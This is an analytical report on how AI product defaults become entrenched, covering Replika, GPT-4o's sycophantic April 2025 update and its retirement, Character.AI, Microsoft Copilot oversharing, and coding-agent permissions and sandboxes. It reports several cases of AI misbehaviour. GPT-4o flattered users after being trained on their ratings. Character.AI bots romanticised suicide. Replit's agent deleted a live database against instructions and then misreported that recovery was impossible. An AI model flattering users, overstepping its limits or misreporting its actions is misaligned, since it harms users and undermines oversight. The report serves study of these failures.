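A company can change a chatbot's personality without breaking anyone's code, but people who talk to it every day may feel they have lost someone. Replika removed sexual role play in February 2023 and restored it for existing users about seven weeks later. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back within a day and retired it six months later. Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025 and did not reverse the decision.

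### Replika's reversal

Replika is an American companion app whose chatbot can act as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. It reached the main app stores in November 2017. Basic conversation was free. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life and let users choose the kind of relationship. Roughly half the users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Subscribers could also exchange sexual messages with it, a feature known as erotic role play.

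On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role play for adults everywhere, without telling them. Chatbots that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit, where many users gathered, posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

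On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version. People who joined later, who had never had the feature, did not get that option. This is unusually clear evidence of path dependence, because Luka offered two versions of the same app at the same time and restored the feature only for users who had built a relationship around it.

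Other users had wanted less sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes complaints from people who had installed Replika to discuss their problems and received unwanted advances or "sexy images". Some accused the company of using sex to sell subscriptions. The February update may have been an improvement for these users. A setting controlled by each adult would have served both groups better than any single default.

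### How Replika's users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit. On average, the users felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, but not as close as to a family member. They were an unusual group, since they felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn permanently losing various things, from 0 to 100. Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47.

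The researchers then compared 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, before and after the update:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with words suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

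Posts showed no similar swing in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is the likely cause. The size of the harm is less certain. Software sorted the posts by emotion, and two researchers who read 100 of those classed as sad found explicit sadness in 65. Forty of the 100 linked that sadness to the loss of the original Replika. Upset people also post more than contented ones. Even after the removal, fewer than one post in 150 contained the mental health terms.

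These posts end in February, before Luka restored the feature, so they cannot show whether the reversal helped. The researchers tested whether being able to go back helps in an experiment that asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their companion. When the update made the companion cold and uninterested, users' mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if they were told they could return to the old version. When the update changed nothing, the average was 8 without the option to return and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. Being able to go back therefore removed only part of the loss, at least in an imagined situation.

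In a last experiment, with 302 users, some imagined that their companion had simply become better at understanding language. They scored 21 for mourning, against 14 when nothing had changed. The difference is small, but it means even an upgrade can feel like a loss. When the improved companion could also be in love with more than 600 other users at once, the score rose to 40.

### From feedback button to training signal

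ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings began as a way to send feedback, and a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. OpenAI also counted them when it tested a new model on a small share of users. In spring 2025, it started using them as a reward in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this training works. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses. Software scores each one on signals such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The training then makes the model more likely to write responses with high scores. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, as Facebook's engineers did with likes and comments.

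Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a café that has no customers yet. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and 0.6 on expected user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on ratings, because she gives the rating within seconds and will not know for months whether the advice was good. The total score depends on the weight of the ratings:

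| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 | Flattering |

If one change to the training raises the weight by 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher. Two such changes together make the flattering answer score higher, although each looked harmless when tested alone. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it gave a similar explanation for its April update. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had seemed beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

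### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o to all users on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions in the model's system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

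Every kind of test that OpenAI used had missed the problem or had failed to stop the release:

- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding and general behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** concentrated mainly on malicious users who try to get dangerous help.
- **A trial with a small number of users** showed that they liked the new version.
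- **Expert testers** had not been asked to look for flattery, though some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off".

The trial was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model to earn good ones. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but could not show that the answers were good for people. The expert testers' unease was the only independent warning. OpenAI released the model despite this warning because users had responded positively, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

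OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also admitted that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of several. In the longer account, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat a personality problem as a reason to hold back a model, even when trial results looked good.

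OpenAI also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. That made the old rating buttons a worse guide to whether an answer was good. A programmer can run a suggested fix and rate whether it worked, but someone who asks whether to leave a marriage can rate only how the answer feels. Ratings are still plentiful and easy to collect, and a new chatbot company would surely use them too. OpenAI's mistake was to give them more weight in training just as answers were becoming harder for users to judge, and this had little to do with being unable to change an old design.

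### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, though it restored the model only for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says some people had grown attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style. The April rollback had removed the most flattering version, but people still found the earlier one warm.

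OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking. OpenAI then tried to make the replacement more acceptable by working on personality in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and letting users choose a tone, such as "Friendly", and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

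On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. This figure understates the remaining demand. Only paying subscribers could select a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Even at 0.1 percent, every 100 million daily users would include 100,000 who chose GPT-4o.

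The figure also doesn't measure how much the model meant to them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions in the days before the retirement. OpenAI had made this easier by leaving GPT-4o in its API, where a developer could connect it to a new chat window. That might restore the style of the answers, but users would have to supply their saved memories and old conversations again.

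Restoring an old model is fairly simple for its owner. OpenAI still had the earlier versions and the machines to run them, and it took about a day both to roll back the April update and to bring back GPT-4o in August. The April update had been public for only a few days, so hardly anyone had learned to rely on it. By August, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months. OpenAI needed another six months, two successor models and new controls for tone to withdraw it for good.

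In August 2025 OpenAI was mildly locked in to GPT-4o, because it was unwilling to anger its subscribers by retiring the model. By February 2026 the replacement was better and fewer people depended on GPT-4o, so OpenAI retired it. The company would not have built GPT-4o again by then, but it had kept the model for half a year because its customers were used to it.

### Promises about retired models

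Developers have long expected notice before a product or model is withdrawn, and companies have begun to make promises to ordinary users too. In its January announcement, OpenAI said it would "always be clear about what's changing and when". It had announced in November 2025 that it would withdraw the first GPT-5 models in three months, but users of GPT-4o, the model with the most devoted following, got 15 days' notice.

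Companies that pay for ChatGPT get more help with model changes than individual users do. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available for a limited time while an organisation adapts its projects. Individual users have had to get used to models being replaced quickly. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 friendlier partly in response to the protests over GPT-4o, and it removed that model from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

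In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, as well as safety and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

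A company that preserves a retired model's weights can bring the model back, but is not obliged to. Users can talk to it again only if the company also pays for computers to run it. None of these promises guarantees that an individual user can keep a familiar chatbot.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI accepted users aged 13 and over, and let them talk for as long as they liked with characters that other users had invented. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the app was extremely popular with children from its earliest days. She and her colleagues found many characters devoted to suicide. These characters were often described as having expertise in prevention, but the conversations romanticised suicide, and one character discouraged a reporter from calling a hotline.

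In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, and she alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and caused his death. Another lawsuit followed in Texas that December. Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Pennsylvania's medical board went to court in May, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026).

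Character.AI first tried milder measures. It gave parents information about their children's use, filtered the characters that teenagers could find, limited romantic conversation and told users how long they had been chatting. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, said the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of these changes, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

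On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, Fortune). It planned a separate version for teenagers with other creative features. It would analyse users' behaviour to find those who had given a false age and, if that was not enough, check their face or an identity document. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, expected more teenagers to leave.

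A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some children might harm themselves when Character.AI withdrew their chatbots and asked the state to alert the public, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI said it had consulted specialists in teenagers' online safety and was reducing the permitted hours before the cut-off. Replika gave its adult users no such warning in 2023.

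Nobody has published a count that isolates the restriction's effect on use. Character.AI told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the app. A notice from the states cited more than 20 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A fall is plausible, but the two numbers may cover different dates or count users differently. The company did not say whether it measured its figures before or after the restriction, which it phased in over several months.

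Character.AI also had less reason to give in to users than Replika or OpenAI. Those companies restored their old chatbots mostly to adults, many of whom were paying customers. Restoring open-ended chat to children would have brought Character.AI more lawsuits. A company starting today would have the same reason to keep children out, so once the legal risk was clear, current incentives no longer supported the early decision to admit them.

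### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, eleven months after the cut-off date for teenage users, and the filing put its stored chats up for sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement, blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The company's accounts suggest that something other than the loss of teenagers ruined it, despite the timing.

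Revenue rose after the restriction. According to the new chief executive's sworn declaration, reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), monthly subscription revenue grew from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue that August was $5.3 million, the highest the company had reported.

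Character.AI's revenue never covered the cost of its computing. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). After switching to cheaper chips and other companies' freely available models, it spent $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. With 12 million monthly users, that came to 58 cents per user each month, not counting salaries, while revenue was 44 cents per user.

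In August 2026 Character.AI was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. To close that gap, the missing teenagers would have had to bring in more revenue than all its other users combined, without adding to its computing costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal troubles.

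Admitting teenagers probably did more damage than later restricting them. It exposed the company to expensive lawsuits that, by the company's account, discouraged investors. Other AI companies also lose money on each user, but they have been able to raise more money or use profits from other businesses.

### Is emotional support from AI path dependent?

Most of the people in these cases had sought out a companion or become fond of a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that reliance also develops among people who wanted neither a companion nor an attachment to a chatbot, through a process they call path dependence. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions a quarrel with a colleague and receives a kind reply. The next time something goes wrong, they are a little more likely to turn to the AI instead of calling a friend.

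Its main evidence is a study run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, without any instruction to act as a companion. The researchers assigned each participant to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, and asked at the beginning and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI:

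| Conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Free choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

The contrast between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations changed what people said they preferred. It is weaker evidence about how they behave, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who tells a survey they would choose an AI may still phone their sister. The results also cover only 28 days, so the shift might fade once the daily conversations end.

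Other data support the claim that such use is common. In a representative American survey, about 25 percent of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support, and companies report that such use makes up roughly 3 percent of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. It is less certain that people usually start using AI this way unintentionally. The evidence comes largely from an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which leaves out people who received a kind reply once and gave it no further thought. The experiment does not settle this, because one group was told to discuss personal matters.

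The paper's remaining claims rest on argument. It argues that an AI which is always available makes friends seem more demanding by comparison, which makes it harder to return to them, and that this effect is stronger than when one human confidant crowds out another. The paper has no measurements comparing the two effects. It gives reasons to expect that people would become lonelier or worse at friendship, but does not show that they did. It recommends that chatbots tell users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and that regulators limit how much a chatbot remembers from such conversations.

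The experiment also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that participants may have discovered that ChatGPT was better at listening than they had assumed. In that case, a well-informed newcomer would make the same choice, and path dependence would not be needed to explain it. To test this, researchers could give one group a month with an AI followed by a month of regular talks with a person, reverse the order for another group, and see whether the groups' preferences still differed at the end.

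The protests over GPT-4o fit path dependence more closely. Some people who had used GPT-4o for a year wanted it back even though its successor was more capable, while people who first used ChatGPT after August 2025 had no reason to miss it.

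## Workplace and coding assistants: permissions inherited from the user

Many workplace assistants can open files, change them and run programs, so their makers had to decide which files and programs each assistant could use. Most gave the assistant the same permissions as the person using it, so an accountant's AI assistant can open the invoices folder if the accountant can.

The rule saved a lot of work because companies already had settings for who could open which document. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that an assistant that inherits an employee's access can reuse those settings, so nobody has to write the company's policy a second time. The rule also sounds safe, since the assistant can't do anything its user couldn't do herself.

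Employees usually have more permissions than they need. Since the 1970s, security specialists have recommended least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its current task requires. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for giving everyone in a role the same access because nobody could adjust an employee's permissions for each new task. The extra permissions did limited harm while people never opened most of the files available to them. Assistants that only suggested wording hardly changed that, but an assistant that searches every file its user can open, or runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon, makes far more use of the same permissions.

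### Old sharing settings and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went on general sale to large companies in November 2023, answers questions using a company's own emails, chats, calendars and documents. Many of the documents are in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files. Microsoft says Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to view. Copilot "always operates as the signed-in user", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (2024).

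Employees and administrators had built up those permissions over many years. In the Microsoft blog post *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) attributes most oversharing inside companies to configuration rather than bad intentions. Some sites are open to the whole company, some sharing options default to "everyone", and some files have permissions that no longer match those of their site.

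Suppose a personnel manager at a company of 3,000 people saved a salary spreadsheet in 2016. She wanted two colleagues to see it, and the quickest way was to share the folder with "everyone except external users", a built-in group that contains all employees. The folder had a dull name, and nobody else had a reason to look for it. If each employee had a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across the file in any year, the expected number of discoveries over eight years would be 3,000 × 8 / 100,000 = 0.24, so most likely nobody outside the personnel department ever opened it.

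The company buys Copilot in 2024, having changed no permissions since 2016. An employee preparing for her pay review asks what team leaders earn. Copilot searches everything she can open, finds the spreadsheet and summarises it, although she didn't know the file existed and wasn't looking for anything secret. If one employee in 50 asks a similar question that year, 60 people learn their colleagues' salaries.

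Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report that some companies deployed Copilot and then found that employees could read sensitive personnel files or an executive's inbox. "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails," said a Microsoft employee who knew of the complaints. Other companies had noticed the danger earlier and paused their deployments. Willison (2024) called their worry "much more banal" than the usual fears about AI and private data, because it stemmed from companies not having the right access controls.

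### Hiding files and repairing permissions

Microsoft could not simply cancel every old sharing setting, because employees still relied on many of them and only the customer could tell which. It therefore offered some controls that hide files from Copilot and others that change who can open them:

| Measure | What it does | Changes who can open the files? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits companywide search and Copilot to 100 chosen sites, plus files the user already works with | No | Leaves out most sites except in small organisations |
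| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a chosen site from companywide search and Copilot | No | Copilot has less material and may give incomplete answers |
| Data loss prevention policy | Stops Copilot from using files and emails with certain labels | No | Protects only what somebody, or some software, has labelled |
| Restricted access control | Admits only a named group to a site, whatever older links allow | Yes | People outside the group lose access they may need |
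| Removal of the "everyone except external users" permission from the top level of OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage | Ends one broad form of sharing | Yes | Owners have to share the files again, one by one |

Restricted SharePoint Search came out in 2024 as a stopgap. Office 365 for IT Pros called it "pretty severe", since even the writer's own small organisation had more than 400 sites. The alternative is to review every site. At two hours each, 400 sites would take one person 20 working weeks, and a large company may have many thousands of sites.

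Restricted Content Discovery is more selective, because administrators choose which sites to hide. It is off by default, and Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing it makes Copilot's answers less accurate. Hiding a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to take effect in Copilot. Until this summer, Copilot could still show a user files from a hidden site if she had opened them recently. Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot* explains that an update Microsoft (2026) announced in July closed this gap.

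Microsoft is now pushing customers to repair permissions instead of hiding files from Copilot. On 31 July 2026 it stopped letting new customers turn on the 100-site limit, and it will withdraw the limit on 31 January 2027, after which Copilot will follow each site's permissions, according to Collab365's *Microsoft ends Restricted SharePoint Search in January 2027*. Microsoft has also reversed some defaults. It scheduled the removal of the "everyone except external users" (EEEU) permission from OneDrive for April to September 2025, according to its notice *We will remove the EEEU sharing permission from root web* (2025). It also advises administrators to make sharing links default to specific people rather than the whole company. In August 2026, nearly three years after Copilot went on sale, Microsoft introduced a report that lists every item a company has shared with everyone, which suggests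 that customers were still cleaning up their permissions.

### How widespread oversharing is

Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for cleaning up permissions. CoreView, one such company, surveyed 279 people who make decisions about Microsoft 365 and reported in July 2026 that 66 percent of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential SharePoint data (Mitchell, 2026, *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*). CoreView's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that senior managers were afraid of "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up" (*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*).

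Concentric AI, another vendor, calculated that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025 (TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025)). This figure is weak evidence of oversharing because it includes proper uses, such as a finance director's assistant reading confidential budgets, along with improper ones.

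The research firm Gartner has less to gain from alarming figures. Its analysts Goss, Cain and Roth found that 60 percent of the organisations they surveyed were piloting Copilot, and only 6 percent had finished a pilot and were moving to a large deployment. They concluded that worries about oversharing and security significantly affected these decisions. But 72 percent of respondents also said employees struggled to fit Copilot into their daily routines, so permissions were not the only obstacle.

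### Confidential emails in 2026

Companies can label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from using it. A fault that came to light on 21 January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise such emails anyway. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the fault affected messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders but not their inboxes. Microsoft fixed it for customers worldwide and told ITPro that it "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*).

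That is plausible, because people can normally read the emails they have written. But the labels were meant to make an exception to the inherited permissions, so that an employee may read a message and her assistant may not. Some companies need this exception because regulations forbid them from letting AI process certain personal data.

When an assistant starts with all of its user's access, every exception requires an extra check, and if that check fails, the assistant has full access again. If the assistant instead started with no access and administrators added one source at a time, failures would more often leave it with too little access. But somebody would have to approve each source before the assistant was of any use.

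### GitHub Copilot, from suggesting lines to running commands

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code, released a preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. It displayed a suggested line or function in grey after the cursor, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept it. Copilot could not save a file or run a program. A bad suggestion had no effect until the programmer accepted it and ran the code, so her account's other permissions hardly mattered.

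GitHub added a chat window to Copilot in 2023. In February 2025 it previewed an agent mode, in which Copilot edits several files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again. Three months later it introduced a coding agent that runs on GitHub's servers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that this agent can save its work to a branch, a separate line of development, but cannot write directly to the main version of the code.

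Agents on a programmer's own computer have usually had fewer limits. They run with the user's privileges, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). A programmer's account can typically delete her personal documents and read the keys to her employer's servers, so an agent running under it has that access even when its task is only to correct a web page.

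Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 207 of them the reporter had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack:

- 44 percent involved agents overwriting or otherwise writing to files, 39 percent involved deletion and 17 percent involved leaked secrets.
- 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.
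- Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the cases involved damage that nobody could fully repair.

The reports show where agents cause damage but not how often, because people post about disasters far more than about routine use. An agent with access only to its project could not have caused the harm in that 42 percent.

### Why approval prompts weaken

Makers of coding agents first dealt with the risk by having the agent ask for permission. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could read files freely but needed the programmer's approval before changing a file or running most commands.

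Asking the user for approval works well for an occasional action with clear consequences. If each request takes 20 seconds to read and understand, five a day take less than two minutes, but 300 take 100 minutes, which is much of the time the agent was supposed to save. One engineer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Careless approval also seldom causes the kind of harm that would teach people to be careful. If one request in 200 is dangerous, a programmer who approves all of them without reading makes the right choice 199 times. Reading does not always help either, because a request may show only an ordinary build command and not the files it will read or change.

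Surveys suggest that many people stop reviewing permission requests closely. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about these requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 20.6 percent approved them by default, and 33.6 percent had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as using the internet or reading secret files. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review.

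Developers who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely to approve without close review (61 percent) than the rest (67 percent), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent) than those who did not (43 percent). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, a check that matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click faster. The volunteers described their own behaviour, and people may be more careless than they admit.

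### Anthropic replaces the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

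The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at her job. But users of the real product also avoided the prompts, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with the checks switched off. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when a question comes once and concerns what they want.

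In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action. The classifier allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent), including 800 that human testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through, so having people read every request as well would have raised the total to 943.

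Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Large business customers initially had to turn auto mode on themselves, so that their administrators could review it. The comparison was run by Anthropic, which sells the product, and the classifier still missed about one in nine planted commands. Anthropic recommends that people still check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

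Claude Code's old default of asking permission before every command was easy to change because few things depended on it. No outside program needed the prompts, most users found them a nuisance, and anyone who prefers them can restore them with a keyboard shortcut. The prompts had been reasonable for an agent that did a few things and waited, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that they kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

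### Replit's single database

Replit is a service where people build and run applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment with Replit when the agent deleted his application's production database, which held its live data. He had told the agent to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

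heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts the damage in proportion. The deleted data was real, but the application was a demonstration. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The report also gives the underlying reason the deletion was possible, which is that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live application. An agent with permission to experiment therefore had permission to destroy.

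Software teams had kept test and live data apart for decades before coding agents. Using one database for both is simpler for a beginner, who can see a change at once and has nothing to configure. The risk was tolerable when a person made the changes, but an agent that changes the database's structure many times a day is much more likely to make a serious mistake.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (NDTV). The company was already starting to separate the databases automatically. It also promised better ways to restore data and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported soon afterwards that the separation was in beta testing.

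On Replit today, the editor and the agent's sessions connect to a development database, and the published application connects to a production one. The code looks up the database's address under the same name in both places, but Replit supplies a different address in each, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the code (Replit). However, the development database may contain only test accounts and sample records, so a change that works there can still fail on live data.

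This comes close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, since the safer design was well known and Replit could build it quickly. Little had locked the company in, but it kept a convenient default after its agent had made that default dangerous.

### Isolated workspaces

An approval request works only if someone reads it, so companies have looked for limits that hold when nobody does. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated workspace that confines the agent to certain files and connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced one for Claude Code. The computer's operating system lets the agent change files only in the project folder and contact only approved servers. Within those limits, the agent needs to ask for approval much less often.

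Anthropic also released a version that runs on its own servers and keeps the user's GitHub password or key out of the workspace. When the agent tries to send code to GitHub, a separate program adds the real credential only after checking that the code is going to the agreed branch.

Isolation interferes with some legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found complaints that sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics chips. The tool then typically offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox. This recreates the approval problem, though with fewer prompts, and after enough of these offers some users switch the sandbox off.

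Zhong and colleagues compared six major coding tools. OpenAI's Codex and Cursor ran commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor offered a sandbox that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none.

Another approach lets the agent work and makes its changes easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 percent) and interrupted users less. The user makes one decision after seeing the results instead of hundreds beforehand. However, undoing changes cannot help with a leaked password, because the recipient still has it.

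### Narrower and expiring permissions

A programmer often connects an agent to GitHub with a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common older kind of token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (code project) the programmer can reach. If she can reach 30 repositories, the agent has 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, though it might need only three to correct a spelling mistake on one page.

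Agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. The same paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 LLM agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary over 30 percent of the time.

For the spelling mistake, a narrow permission could cover only the editing tool and the one file, and expire after an hour. If the agent hands part of the job to a helper, the helper should get even less access. Such limits used to be impractical because an administrator had to set them by hand for every task. An agent's task arrives as written text, so software can work out the permissions when the task begins. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that this protection should last as models improve, because even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

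Permissions that turn out too narrow are inconvenient. An agent allowed to correct a spelling mistake in one file may find the same mistake in a second file and have to stop. A four-hour job outlasts a one-hour permission, so a person or a program has to renew it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging authorization systems by wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do so.

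Letting users write the limits may not solve the problem of inherited permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared standing rules with approval of each action and with automated review, using a simulated agent that went beyond its instructions. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and participants had explicitly approved most of what got through.

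### Separate identities for agents

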